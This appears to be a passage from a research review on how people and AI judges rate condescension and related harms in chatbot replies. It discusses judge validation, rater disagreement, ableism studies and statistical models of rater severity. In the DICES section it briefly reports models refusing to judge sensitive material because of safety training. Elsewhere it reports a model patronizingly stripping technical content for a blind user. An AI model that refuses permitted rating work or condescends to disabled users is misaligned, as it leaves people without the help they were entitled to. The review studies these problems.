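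Raters would not have to choose a single label if they could select every answer that seems reasonable. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) call this a response set in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*. They show that forced choices can mislead researchers about which judge is best, because people and models may resolve the same ambiguity differently. In the invented example below, 100 people label a reply that reads like the "you're not broken" opening, and two model judges label it 100 times each.

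| | People | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only "supportive" seems right | 50% | 50% | 80% |
| Both labels seem right | 40% | 40% | 0% |
| Only "patronizing" seems right | 10% | 10% | 20% |
| Picks "patronizing" when both seem right | 25% | 75% | – |
| **"Patronizing" under forced choice** | 20% | 40% | 20% |
| **"Patronizing" in the response set** | 50% | 50% | 20% |

In the forced choice, 20% of people choose "patronizing", made up of the 10% who saw only that label as reasonable and a quarter of the 40% who saw both as reasonable. Judge B also gets 20%, so it appears to match people perfectly, although it never labels the reply as both supportive and patronizing. Judge A's labels match people's when it can choose both, but it appears wrong in the forced choice because it breaks ties the other way. The forced choice also hides that half of the people found "patronizing" a reasonable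 description.

Guerdan and colleagues found a similar effect in real data on toxicity. The judge selected by standard validation performed 34% worse than the one they chose by accounting for ambiguity. The paper's final version, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, covers 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models and reports a worst loss of 31%. The loss could be quite different for condescension, but the problem should be at least as common, since a reply can easily be both kind and demeaning.

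### How closely model judges match people

Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024) made the broadest comparison of model judges with people in *LLMs instead of Human Judges*. They tested 11 models on JUDGE-BENCH, a collection of 20 datasets that cover qualities such as grammar, factual consistency and safety, but not condescension or tone. Agreement with people varied widely. GPT-4o reached a kappa of 0.84 on one test of whether replies followed instructions, but it averaged 0.28 across all the datasets with categorical ratings.

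The closest dataset to condescension is probably DICES, in which large and varied groups of people judged whether chatbot replies were safe. Six models gave valid answers at least 98% of the time across the benchmark, but all six agreed with the pooled human verdict less often than chance would predict, with kappas from -0.24 to -0.02 on the two sets of crowdsourced DICES ratings. Bavaresco and colleagues attribute this partly to the models' safety training, which can make them refuse to judge sensitive material. But the researchers replaced invalid answers with random ones, which would pull kappa toward zero and would not make it negative. The models may have understood the question differently from the raters. A question about condescension is less likely to trigger safety training, so judges might do better on it.

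Raters also disagreed a lot on DICES. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.14 for one crowdsourced set and 0.16 for the other, and the kappa between a single rater's answers and the pooled verdict was only 0.27 and 0.32. These kappas are better understood as the performance of a typical rater, though Bavaresco and colleagues treat them as estimates of the best a model could do, while noting that models may exceed them. A model that learned the majority view could easily beat a typical rater, just as Price and colleagues' classifier matched the pooled verdict on condescending comments better than individual raters did.

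All the models compared matched human judgments more closely on text written by people than on text written by models. This suggests that models may be less reliable at judging chatbot replies, although the two kinds of text also came from different tasks. The models tested, such as GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5, are now old.

Newer judges do much better on some questions about tone. *ConvoDrift* (2026) compared Gemini 3 Flash's labels for shifts of tone in conversations with people's majority labels, and found a kappa of 0.89 for whether the tone changed and 0.93 for the direction of the change. In *What Users Cannot See*, two model judges scored soothing, reframing and endorsement, and their weighted kappas with the average of two clinically trained experts ranged from 0.63 to 0.72. The experts agreed well about soothing (0.80) but poorly about endorsement (0.40), so on endorsement the judges matched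 the experts' average better than the experts matched each other. The researchers warn that this doesn't make the models better judges, because averaging two people's scores removes some of their individual differences.

These results make it plausible that a current model could reliably find unrequested reassurance, but they don't show that it could tell who would mind. Gemini 3 Flash could match the majority on every conversation even if the same 40% of people disagreed with the majority each time. The experts also rated what a reply did rather than how it felt to receive it. Fewer studies compare AI ratings with those of the people a text targets, though researchers have compared AI ratings of ableism with those of disabled people.

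Two other studies suggest that agreement on an overall judgment can hide problems. In *Practicing with Language Models Cultivates Human Empathic Communication* (2026), people chose the more empathic of two conversations. They were more likely to choose the one a model preferred when the model's overall scores for the two were far apart, but gaps in its scores on six components of empathy didn't significantly predict agreement. In *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026), model judges agreed with each other about which reply's tone and style fit the user better, with a kappa of 0.78. But when the prompts were personalized, the human checks were too small and inconsistent to validate the judges. Those cases matter most here because whether a tone fits depends on the user.

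Judges can also be consistently stricter than people. In *Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026), nine models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, rated hateful and other social media comments on items such as respect, humiliation and status. All nine flagged signs of hatefulness more readily than the median human rater. Across a larger group of 33 models, the more capable ones tended to flag less readily (a correlation of 0.52 between capability and the threshold for flagging). If judges of condescension differ in the same way, switching to a newer, more capable judge could lower a chatbot's condescension score even if its replies stayed the same. Hate speech is usually much cruder than a patronizing reply, so the differences may not run in the same direction for condescension.

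### Consistent judges can be consistently wrong

Tiwari (2026), in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, tested whether a judge can be trusted because it gives the same score every time. The judges were two small models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. Each scored the quality of 300 replies three times, from 0 to 100, and nine people scored them too.

| | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
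| Same score all three times | 97.3% of replies | 92.3% of replies |
| Correlation with people's average score | 0.28 | 0.34 |
| Average score compared with people's | 23 points higher | 10 points higher |

The human raters agreed almost perfectly, with an average correlation of 0.97 between pairs, so disagreement among them can't explain the judges' poor results. The replies came from a tiny, outdated model, and the ratings were about quality, not tone. Stronger judges would probably do better, but any judge can be consistent and still inaccurate, because repeating a judgment reveals only rating noise. A judge that treats every exclamation mark as a sign of condescension will make the same mistake on every run.

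A standard formula from psychological testing shows what consistency can and can't do:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(judge's reliability × reliability of people's average)

Reliability here is the correlation between repeated measurements, and the true correlation is the one we would see without noise. If people's average has a reliability of 0.81 and the judge is perfectly consistent, the observed correlation can be at most 0.9. But if the judge is responding to something else and the true correlation is 0.3, the observed one will be 0.27, however many times the judge repeats its ratings. A judge must therefore be consistent to match people closely, but consistency doesn't guarantee a close match.

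Model judges aren't always consistent either. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) had models rate each reply ten times, using a setting that adds some randomness. At least a fifth of the ratings differed from the judge's most frequent score for that reply. Averaging many runs would reduce this noise but not any steady bias.

Running one judge ten times is also no substitute for asking ten readers. Suppose 30% of users would find a reassuring opening demeaning. If the judge passes it all ten times, it agrees with the majority, but its results don't show that anyone would object. Three flags in ten runs would happen to match the share of users who object, but randomness in a model's output has no obvious connection to differences between people. Developers could instead ask the judge to estimate that share, or prompt it to imitate particular raters, but they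 would still need ratings from real users to check its answers.

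## Disabled people rating ableist comments and AI explanations

Research on ableism, or prejudice against disabled people, offers some of the most direct comparisons between AI ratings and ratings by the people a text targets. In *Cold, Calculated, and Condescending*, Phutane, Seelam and Vashistha (2025) had disabled people, non-disabled people and AI systems rate 200 social media comments written by people. Language models also explained their ratings, supposedly for readers who knew little about ableism, and another group of disabled people judged those explanations.

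### Ratings of the comments

The researchers collected 175 ableist comments from earlier papers and from Twitter and Reddit posts in which disabled people called out offensive remarks. They added 25 comments that were harmless or unrelated to disability. They classed 62 of the ableist comments as explicit, such as slurs and threats, and the other 113 as implicit. Many of the implicit ones are condescending compliments, such as "Wow, you're so brave for living with a disability."

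The raters were 130 disabled and 60 non-disabled adults in the United States. Each rated up to ten comments for toxicity and ableism on scales from 1 (not at all) to 10 (extremely). The toxicity scale measured how far a comment creates a hostile or negative environment, and the ableism scale measured how far it carries discriminatory attitudes, misconceptions and stereotypes. Neither scale measures condescension, though the ableism scale comes closer. To make the task less distressing, the form described "a person with a disability" reading the comment, so even the disabled raters were judging it on somebody else's behalf.

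| Average rating | Toxicity, ableist comments | Ableism, ableist comments | Ableism, other comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disabled people | 7.07 | 7.15 | 2.23 |
| Non-disabled people | 6.01 | 6.19 | 2.25 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6.50 | 8.23 | 3.62 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 6.28 | 7.73 | 2.61 |
| Llama 3.1 | 6.91 | 7.34 | 3.21 |
| Gemini Flash | 5.32 | 5.49 | 1.78 |
| Three toxicity classifiers | 3.34 to 4.03 | – | – |

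The toxicity classifiers, including Perspective, gave ableist comments far lower toxicity scores than disabled people did. Language models came closer but still scored some condescending compliments low. Disabled raters gave "You should consider it a gift, autism makes you smart" an average of 9.67, and GPT-4 gave it 3.80. For a comment that praised a blind person's fashion sense, disabled raters averaged 8.40 and Gemini averaged 2.60.

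Part of the gap comes from asking about toxicity rather than ableism. Disabled people's average toxicity and ableism ratings for the ableist comments were nearly the same, while the models' toxicity ratings were about one point lower than their ableism ratings. GPT-4's and Llama's ableism ratings were fairly close to those of disabled people. A developer who asked these models only about toxicity would therefore underestimate how well they can identify patronizing remarks.

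Claude's ableism ratings were more than a point higher than disabled people's for both kinds of comment, so Claude appears to be a more severe rater. For example, Claude gave an ableism rating of 6.6 to a harmless comment pointing out that a word for people with dwarfism is a slur, while disabled raters gave it 1.33.

Disabled people rated the ableist comments about a point higher than non-disabled people did, but rated the other comments almost the same, so a general tendency to give higher ratings does not easily explain the gap. They may have recognized slights that non-disabled people missed. But the researchers had found most of the ableist comments because disabled people objected to them. Remarks that offend only non-disabled people were therefore unlikely to be in the sample, and the study was unlikely to find a gap in the other direction.

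### Condescension in the explanations

The language models also explained each of their ableism ratings. Another 40 disabled people reviewed 100 of these explanations, covering 25 comments. In one survey they assessed a single explanation and suggested improvements, and in another they chose between one by GPT-4 and one by Gemini. They showed no clear preference for any model.

Many participants found the explanations generic, clinical or judgmental. One summed them up as "condemnation with no explanation." Gemini, for example, called a comment about praying for God to take away someone's wheelchair "extremely malicious," but a disabled participant thought that people who say this might not realize that somebody can need a wheelchair permanently. Other participants called the models' explanations rude or condescending, and one worried that a patronizing explanation could lead to more discrimination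 against disabled people.

The comments targeted disabled people, but the explanations were meant for someone who might have made such a comment. When disabled participants called an explanation condescending, at least some of them seem to have been thinking of how it would sound to that person. The study did not survey people unfamiliar with ableism about how the explanations came across to them.

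The researchers told the models to write for someone unfamiliar with ableism and to be as candid and blunt as they liked, which probably affected the tone. GPT-4's explanations averaged 12 words, while those written by disabled people averaged 35. The researchers sorted participants' remarks into themes instead of having them rate condescension. Their results show that some disabled readers found the explanations condescending, but not what share did or whether they would have found human explanations less condescending.

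In *Identifying, Explaining, and Correcting Ableist Language with AI*, Smith, Chilton and Bragg (2026) compared disabled people's notes on ableist language with GPT-4o's. GPT-4o wrote seven short stories about disabled characters, and 110 disabled people marked ableist phrases, explained the problem and suggested corrections. For each story, the researchers merged these notes into one set, keeping the phrases that at least two people had flagged for a similar reason. GPT-4o drafted summaries of the explanations and corrections, which the researchers edited. GPT-4o also produced its own notes on each story. More than 100 other disabled people then judged both sets, believing that an AI had written both.

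Participants agreed with the AI's notes and the human notes equally often (72.3% of the time), but 43.9% preferred the AI's notes overall, 23.4% preferred the human ones, and the rest had no preference. Participants liked the AI's notes for being clear and consistent, although some found the tone sterile. They found the human notes more emotionally resonant but also wordy, with corrections that did not always match the explanations.

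The "human" notes combined the opinions of many people, and the researchers settled disagreements by including both sides, which may be why the notes seemed inconsistent. The researchers had also asked the human writers to sound objective, "like a spell checker would", and to leave out personal stories, although participants in the 2025 study had wanted more warmth and personal experience. The result therefore doesn't show that disabled people prefer an AI's explanations to those of another disabled person.

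Some participants objected to the whole exercise. One wrote that disabled people "are a lot more resilient than you're giving us credit for." Trying to remove condescension can itself seem condescending, so a developer who cut every phrase that any rater disliked might annoy some of the people they meant to protect.

### Model replies to disabled users

Neither study had disabled people judge a chatbot's ordinary replies to disabled users. Kim, Tanase and Mallon (2026) came closer in *DisaBench*. They gave 175 prompts about disability to Llama 4 Maverick, Grok-3 and Phi-4. Some prompts were ordinary questions, such as how a blind person can cook an egg, and others tried to provoke prejudice. Four annotators, all with experience of disability, labeled the 525 replies harmful or safe, two to each reply.

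The annotators disagreed on 143 replies (27.2%), and kappa averaged 0.31. It was lowest (0.09) for replies to prompts about pity and glorification, probably the category closest to condescension. That category had only 11 prompts, or 33 replies, so the figure is imprecise. A fifth rater, chosen for expertise in testing AI systems for harm, settled the disputes, labeling 57 replies harmful and 86 safe. The final labels no longer show which replies people with experience of disability had disagreed on.

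Upadhyay, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *I Am Not a Kiddo!*, put 500 academic questions to five models, with and without a mention of the user's disability. Poole-Dayan and colleagues made a similar comparison using user biographies. When told that a user asking about the Higgs boson was blind and used a screen reader, one model left out nearly all the formal physics it otherwise gave and described an "invisible medium" instead. Screen readers can read out properly formatted mathematics, so the simplification was not needed for access.

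Across all the questions, mentioning a disability reduced technical content much more than it changed tone. The average loss of content was 0.34 on an index from 0 to 1, and the average shift toward a patronizing tone was 0.062. Both figures come from automatic measures of the text and are hard to interpret, because most components of the indices cannot fall below zero. Comparing two answers to the same question would therefore probably give a positive score even if neither prompt mentioned a disability.

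### Harm that outsiders miss or add

Suvarna, Chance and colleagues (2025) found in *ModelCitizens* that whether outsiders underestimate or overestimate offense depends on the group, so the underestimation in Phutane and colleagues' results may not hold for other groups. They took 2,520 statements about eight groups from ToxiGen, a dataset of machine-generated text, and used GPT-4o to write conversations around them, which gave 6,822 posts in all. Three members of the group that a post targeted (insiders) and three other people (outsiders) rated how toxic it would be to that group from 1 to 5, and scores above 3 counted as toxic.

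The two panels disagreed on 27.5% of posts. Suvarna and colleagues call a disagreement "missed harm" when only insiders find the post toxic, and "amplified harm" when only outsiders do.

| Group that the post targets | More common disagreement | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Asian people | Missed harm | 0.32 |
| Black people | Amplified harm | 0.32 |
| LGBTQ+ people | Amplified harm | 0.30 |
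| Women | Amplified harm | 0.47 |
| Jewish people | Amplified harm | 0.41 |
| Latino people | Roughly balanced | 0.34 |
| Mexican people | Roughly balanced | 0.40 |
| Muslims | Roughly balanced | 0.34 |

The toxicity ratings show a similar pattern. Outsiders gave lower ratings than insiders to posts about Asian people, and higher ones to posts about Black people, LGBTQ+ people and women, so no single adjustment would make outsiders' ratings match insiders' for every group. Suvarna and colleagues suggest that Americans may be especially alert to offense against some groups and therefore overestimate it.

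The 27.5% figure probably overstates how much the groups differ, because panels of three often disagree by chance. If every insider and outsider had a 30% chance of calling a post toxic, each panel would have a 21.6% chance of a majority calling it toxic, and the two panels would reach different verdicts 34% of the time. These chance disagreements would split evenly between missed and amplified harm, as the observed disagreements roughly did for Latino people, Mexican people and Muslims. The lopsided results for the other groups are better evidence of a real difference. Comparing two panels of insiders would show how much disagreement to expect by chance.

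Suvarna and colleagues recommend treating insiders' labels as the standard. They trained three versions of a Llama model and tested how often each matched insiders' verdicts on 669 other posts. The version trained on insiders' labels matched 75.2% of the time, compared with 74.9% for pooled labels and 72.3% for outsiders' labels. Without this training, the model matched 64.3% of the time. Training on outsiders' labels therefore produced almost three-quarters of the improvement that training on insiders' labels did, and the gap between insiders' and pooled labels is about two posts.

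These are ratings of toxicity in machine-written statements about groups that did not include disabled people. A chatbot's condescending reply is usually much milder and addresses one user. Outsiders may miss more of this harm because recognizing it requires knowing what a polite remark implies. They may also report harm where there is none, by taking offense at a plain explanation that the user wanted.

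### Letting the affected group decide

One argument for letting insiders decide is that they know things outsiders don't. One comment in Phutane and colleagues' dataset told someone that blind people can't have light-sensitive migraines. A disabled participant explained that many legally blind people have some sight. A rater who didn't know this might accept the comment as a correction, and probably wouldn't notice how dismissive it was.

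Outsiders also have to guess how a reply strikes the person it addresses, which is a reason to prefer that person's own rating over ratings from others in their group. A blind rater reading a reply to another blind user is also guessing, although probably with better information. The same was true of the dialect speakers who rated ChatGPT's replies to other people's messages.

It isn't always clear who counts as an insider. Kim and colleagues' four annotators had experience of mobility impairments, neurodiversity, mental health conditions and low vision, but the prompts also covered deafness. Someone with low vision may know little more than a non-disabled person about what Deaf people find patronizing. The annotators tended to give the highest harm ratings to prompts in categories connected with their own disabilities.

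Even people who clearly belong to a group can disagree widely. In *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) studied slurs that some members of the targeted groups have reclaimed, using them with pride or affection. They collected 100 online texts for each of three slurs: the f-word (against gay people), the b-word (against women) and the n-word (against Black people). Six members of the LGBTQIA+ community judged the f-word texts, nine women judged the b-word texts and six Black people judged the n-word texts. The raters also said whether they would want a text reported as hate speech if its author belonged to the targeted group, and whether they would if the author did not.

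| Krippendorff's alpha | f-word | b-word | n-word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the use derogatory? | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| What kind of reclaiming is it, if any? | 0.07 | 0.18 | 0.05 |
| Report it if the author is an insider? | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| Report it if the author is an outsider? | 0.24 | 0.25 | −0.06 |

No question had an alpha above 0.33. In follow-up interviews, raters traced some of their differences to upbringing and culture. One trans participant thought the f-word had been reclaimed mainly by gay men and so belonged to another group. Chance and colleagues conclude that insiders' labels alone are not a reliable standard. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on rater disagreement, similarly warns that group identity does not consistently predict how individuals label texts.

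Chance and colleagues recruited raters through organizations for people in AI, so the raters don't represent their communities. Nobody judged the same text twice, so some of the disagreement may be rating noise. Slurs are also a difficult case because their meaning depends so much on the speaker, whereas chatbot users at least know they are talking to a chatbot. But Kim and colleagues found similarly low agreement about model replies, so the problem isn't limited to slurs.

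A low alpha makes the average of a small group unreliable. If alpha is the agreement between individual raters and k is the number of raters per text, the expected correlation between the averages of two such panels is roughly

correlation = k × alpha / (1 + (k − 1) × alpha)

With an alpha of 0.17 and six raters per text, the average ratings of two panels from the same community would correlate at 0.55, so the panels would rank the texts quite differently. Raising the correlation to 0.8 would take about 20 raters per text, or 76 if alpha were 0.05. When texts contained the n-word and the author was an outsider, raters wanted to report them 54% of the time, but agreed on which ones to report slightly less often than chance would predict. The 54% therefore reflects how ready the raters were to report in general and gives almost no information about any one text.

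More raters would make the average more stable but would not make the group unanimous. If 40 of 100 blind raters found a reassuring reply demeaning, a majority vote would still label it harmless, overruling the 40 as a general panel might have.

Ratings from members of a group should therefore count most when researchers are measuring how a reply comes across to that group, as long as they recruit enough members and report how their opinions divide. Outsiders' ratings are worth recording separately, because changing a reply that only outsiders object to may not help its intended readers. Some of Smith and colleagues' participants complained about such changes, including one that removed a character's deafness from a story.

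An affected group can also have authority over what researchers measure. When Kim and colleagues drew up their list of harms, disabled contributors could veto any category they did not consider meaningful. The contributors could agree that pity belonged on the list even though the annotators rarely agreed about which replies expressed it.

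## Separating harsh raters from different readings

When people disagree about a reply, some may be harsh raters, who find most replies a little condescending, while others may object to something in this one. Researchers can tell these apart more easily with a crossed design, in which every rater judges every text, because a harsh rater's scores are high across the whole set. In most of the studies described so far, each rater judged only some of the texts, so a high score could come from a harsh rater or from an unusually condescending text.

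*DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) describes a large crossed study of chatbot replies, but the study is about safety rather than condescension. For DICES-350, 123 people in the United States judged the same 350 conversations, in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something unsafe. Raters answered 16 questions about the chatbot's last reply, covering harmful content, bias, misinformation, politics and policy violations. If a rater answered yes to any question, the researchers counted the overall verdict as unsafe. Just over 60% of the verdicts were safe, 33% were unsafe, and the rest were unsure.

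None of the 16 questions is about condescension, and "you're not broken" would probably pass them all. Calling a reply unsafe after a single yes may also exaggerate differences in raters' severity. Suppose one rater says yes to each question 2% of the time and another 5%. If their answers to the 16 questions are independent, the first will call 28% of replies unsafe and the second 56%. Ratings on a single question about condescension might differ less.

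### Who disagreed with whom

Papers on DICES-350 give different numbers of raters because they exclude different people. Aroyo and colleagues removed 19 of the 123 for poor work, such as rushing or giving every conversation the same label, which left 104. Movva, Koh and Pierson (2024), in *Annotation alignment*, removed only the 11 who disagreed with the majority more than 80% of the time, which left 112. Neither number is the right one, because a rater who calls every conversation safe may be clicking without reading or may have an extremely high threshold for calling something unsafe, and the ratings alone don't show which. Strict filters can therefore make raters look more alike than they are.

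In *GRASP*, Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2023) used the 104 raters to test whether people agree more with members of their own group. They calculated Krippendorff's alpha within each group, and a similar statistic for pairs of one member and one outsider. The ratio of the first to the second is above 1 if members agree more with each other than with outsiders.

| Group | Raters | Agreement within the group | Agreement with outsiders | Ratio |
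|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latine women | 12 | 0.238 | 0.199 | 1.20 |
| White men | 9 | 0.218 | 0.173 | 1.26 |
| Black women | 16 | 0.213 | 0.188 | 1.13 |
| White women | 16 | 0.114 | 0.152 | 0.75 |
| Asian women | 9 | 0.073 | 0.134 | 0.54 |

Even the most cohesive group agreed only weakly, and Asian women agreed more with outsiders than with each other. To test whether the results could be due to chance, the researchers shuffled the demographic profiles among the raters many times and counted how often the shuffled groups produced figures as extreme as the real ones. Age and gender made no significant difference by themselves. Of the 15 agreement figures and ratios in the table, only White men's ratio and Latine women's agreement with outsiders stayed significant after correction for the number of tests.

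Movva and colleagues also correlated each rater's verdicts with GPT-4's and found that the correlations varied a lot within groups. Their standard deviation was 0.107 across the whole pool, and between 0.075 and 0.132 within groups of the same race and gender. If race and gender explained most of the differences between raters, the figures within groups would have been clearly smaller.

The raters' majority verdicts also differed from those of trust and safety experts on 34% of conversations. The experts said unsafe and the majority said safe on 30% of conversations, while the reverse happened on only 4%. This imbalance suggests that the experts were mostly applying a stricter standard. If they had just read the conversations differently, more of the disagreements would probably have gone the other way.

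### Splitting a rating into parts

A simple model makes the difference between severity and interpretation precise:

rating = overall mean + text effect + rater severity + rater-by-text interaction + noise

The text effect is how far a text's average rating lies above or below the overall mean. Rater severity is how far a rater's average rating lies above or below that mean. The remaining variation is interaction between rater and text, or noise. In the table below, two pairs of raters each rate three replies for condescension on a scale from 1 to 5.

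| Pair | Rater | Ratings | Severity | Ratings with severity removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same order | A | 1, 2, 3 | −1 | 2, 3, 4 |
| Same order | B | 3, 4, 5 | +1 | 2, 3, 4 |
| Opposite orders | C | 1, 2, 3 | 0 | 1, 2, 3 |
| Opposite orders | D | 3, 2, 1 | 0 | 3, 2, 1 |

The ratings from A and B have an overall mean of 3. A's average is 2 and B's is 4, so their severities are −1 and +1. The three replies average 2, 3 and 4, which gives text effects of −1, 0 and +1. These numbers reproduce every rating exactly, so A and B agree completely once we remove severity. For example, B's rating of the last reply is 3 + 1 + 1 = 5.

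C and D both average 2, so there is no difference in severity to remove. All three replies also average 2, so the text effects are zero. The raters' disagreement is therefore all interaction or noise. Reporting only the averages would make the three replies look equally good, although each rater has a clear favorite.

With many raters and texts, researchers estimate how much each part varies, and they call these estimates variance components. In *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023) fitted a model that estimates them to DICES-350 and a companion set of 990 conversations, with 252 raters in total. Their estimates imply that differences between conversations account for about 32% of the variance on the model's underlying scale, and differences in rater severity for almost as much, about 28%. The other 40% is interaction and noise combined.

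Demographics explained little of the variation in raters' severity. When Homan and colleagues added race, gender, age and education to the model, the variance between raters fell by only about 8%. That comparison is rough, because 44 raters didn't report their race and the two versions of the model may not include the same raters.

Severity matters less in a crossed design, because a harsh rater raises every text's average by the same amount and leaves the order of the texts unchanged. This may help explain two apparently conflicting results from DICES-350. Alpha for pairs made up of a man and a woman was only 0.175, yet when Movva and colleagues split the raters into random halves, the two halves' averages correlated at 0.95. Averaging over 56 people per half would produce that correlation if any two raters' verdicts correlated at about 0.25. That is higher than 0.175, probably in part because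 differences in severity lower alpha but not correlation.

The same 0.25 predicts how closely smaller panels match the pool's average. A typical rater should correlate with that average at about 0.50, and the mean of three raters at about 0.71. Movva and colleagues found correlations of 0.51 and 0.72. GPT-4's correlation was 0.59, higher than a typical rater's but lower than a three-rater panel's.

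### Why noise takes a second rating

DICES-350 has only one rating from each rater on each conversation, so researchers can't fully separate the interaction between rater and conversation from noise. Rater D's scores of 3, 2 and 1 might reflect a stable dislike of the first reply or a moment's distraction. More raters wouldn't help, because each new person would also rate each reply only once.

A second rating from D would help. If D gives 3, 2, 1 again next week, the reversed order probably reflects a difference in interpretation. If D gives 1, 2, 3, the reversal was probably noise. For a whole study, the noise variance is half the average squared difference between two ratings of the same text by the same person. Suppose interaction and noise together have a variance of 1.0, and the average squared difference is 1.2. Noise then accounts for 0.6 and interaction for the remaining 0.4.

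If the leftover variation is mostly noise, there are no distinct audiences, and collecting more ratings will average it out. If it is mostly interaction between rater and reply, a developer who rewrites a reply to please one group of readers may annoy another.

When raters score the same replies twice, they may remember their earlier answers and repeat them to seem consistent, which makes noise look smaller than it is. Raters who are in a bad mood the second time may score everything higher, which researchers should treat as a change in severity, not as noise in the ratings of individual replies. Waiting a week or two and changing the order of the replies would make raters less likely to remember their earlier answers. To limit the extra work, raters could repeat 30 or 40 replies instead of the whole set.

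Researchers can recover part of the interaction from single ratings if they know which feature of the texts to look for, because noise won't follow that feature consistently. Homan and colleagues used a model in which raters could differ in how strongly they reacted to the degree of harm that experts saw in a conversation. This improved the fit slightly, although raters differed much less in this reaction than in their overall severity. For condescension, the test suggested earlier, with reassurance added to half of the replies, would serve the same purpose. It would still miss any interaction that depends on a feature the researchers hadn't thought of.

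### The many-facet Rasch model

A fully crossed design becomes impractical with thousands of texts. *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory* (Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues, 2020) used 50,070 social media comments and 11,143 raters, who labeled 26 comments each. The raters' sets of comments overlapped, so the researchers could compare two raters indirectly, through others who shared comments with them. If A is harsher than B on the comments they share, and B is harsher than C on others, A is probably harsher than C.

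The resulting scale, known as Measuring Hate Speech, combines ten items. Four of them are close to condescension: whether a comment is respectful, whether it insults, whether it humiliates, and what status it gives a group relative to others. Raters answer each item by choosing one of several ordered labels. A many-facet Rasch model then estimates a position for every comment, item and rater on one scale. For any two neighboring labels, k and the one below it,

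log(probability of label k / probability of label k − 1) = θ − δ − α − τ

- θ is how hateful the comment is.
- δ is the difficulty of the item. An item about genocide would have a high δ, because only extreme comments get high labels on it.
- α is the rater's position.
- τ is how hard it is to get label k instead of the one below it.

Kennedy and colleagues call α severity, but it works in the opposite direction from rater severity as defined here, because a rater with a high α gives lower labels. For a yes-or-no item with δ and τ at zero and a comment with θ at 1, a rater with an α of 0 says yes 73% of the time. This rises to 88% at an α of −1 and falls to 50% at an α of 1. The model can use α to correct for which raters happened to judge each comment. If two people who say yes to nearly everything say yes to a comment, its estimated θ rises less than if the same answers came from two raters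 who rarely say yes.

The method requires each rater to be consistent, so that one number describes how that person responds to all comments and items, but it doesn't require raters to agree with each other. Kennedy and colleagues point out that people with different positions *should* label the same comment differently. They report a reliability of 94% for the raters' positions, so the scale distinguished harsh raters from lenient ones well. But each rater had provided about 260 labels, and estimating a rater's severity from only a few ratings is much harder.

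A rater like D doesn't fit the model because it has no term for interaction. D's severity is zero, so the model predicts that D will order the replies as other people do, and each departure looks like an error. Kennedy and colleagues removed raters whose labels seemed poor, judging this partly by how well the raters fitted the model. This is a sensible way to catch careless workers, but it could also remove somebody who reliably hears contempt in reassurance and none in pedantry. Such people may be poorly served at later stages too. In *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?*, Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026) found across 46 datasets that models less accurately predict the labels of people who often disagree with others.

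The model also depends on all ten items measuring the same thing. That may be reasonable for hate speech, which Kennedy and colleagues place on a scale from genocidal to supportive, but it would be risky for condescension. A condescending remark such as "You're so brave for living with a disability" might be rated respectful and end up on the supportive side of the scale. In Fleisig and colleagues' dialect study, average condescension and respect were both higher for non-standard varieties, so a scale that treated them as opposites would have canceled out part of the result. Researchers could use the method for chatbot replies, but they would need new items and should check that ratings on those items rise and fall together.

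### When correcting for severity erases something real

A rater's average can be high because of the rater's own habits. For example, a person with a strong hostile attribution bias may score most ambiguous replies high. The average can also be high because the texts in the study demean people like the rater. A severity correction can't separate these two causes, so it treats both as habit.

Correcting for harsh raters can also remove differences in how raters read a comment. In Phutane and colleagues' study, disabled raters on average scored ableist comments 0.96 points higher for ableism than non-disabled raters did, but scored the other comments 0.02 points lower. If the study had contained only the ableist comments, the 0.96-point gap would have looked like severity alone, and a correction would have removed all of it.

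Including the harmless comments doesn't fully solve the problem. They made up only 25 of the 200 comments, so a disabled rater who saw a typical mix would still average about 0.84 points higher than a non-disabled one. Subtracting that difference would shrink the gap on the ableist comments from 0.96 to 0.12, but it would also make disabled raters seem 0.86 points more lenient than non-disabled raters on the harmless ones. The severity estimate therefore depends partly on which texts the researchers chose.

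One safeguard is to estimate rater severity only from texts that should affect all groups alike, such as plainly respectful replies and insults aimed at nobody in particular. Researchers can then use that estimate to correct the ratings of other texts. This assumes that severity on those texts carries over to subtler ones, so researchers should also publish the uncorrected ratings.

Whether to correct for rater severity depends on the purpose of the ratings. If different people rated two chatbots, the correction makes the comparison fairer, because otherwise one chatbot could score worse just for getting a harsher panel. If the purpose is to find out how many users feel talked down to, the correction is a mistake. Harsh raters represent users who are just as easily offended, and the correction would remove part of the reaction those users actually have.

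### Random effects in a study of AI empathy

Studies of AI replies often use random effects to account for rater severity. In *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses*, Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues (2026) had 500 people rate 593 replies to Reddit posts for empathy on a five-point scale. People with a background in psychology wrote 290 of the replies, and GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 wrote the rest. Each person rated four to eight replies, and each reply received at least four ratings.

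The researchers wanted to compare these four kinds of writer, so they gave each its own average, called a fixed effect. They used random effects for the 500 people and 593 replies, which were samples from much larger populations and not of interest individually. The model assumes that raters' severities vary around zero and estimates how widely, and it does the same for replies. This keeps the results from looking more certain than they are. Eight ratings from one harsh person are weaker evidence than one rating from each of eight people, but a model that assumed all the ratings were independent would treat both sets as equally strong evidence.

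Human replies averaged 3.71, and model replies averaged between 4.14 and 4.20. Every rater scored at least one human reply and one model reply, so differences in how harshly people rate are unlikely to explain the gap.

Two random effects still don't separate interaction from noise. They also account for people who rate everything low, but not for people who like human replies and dislike the models' style. Researchers can account for this preference by letting the gap between human and model replies vary by rater, although four to eight ratings per person wouldn't be enough to estimate anyone's preference very precisely.

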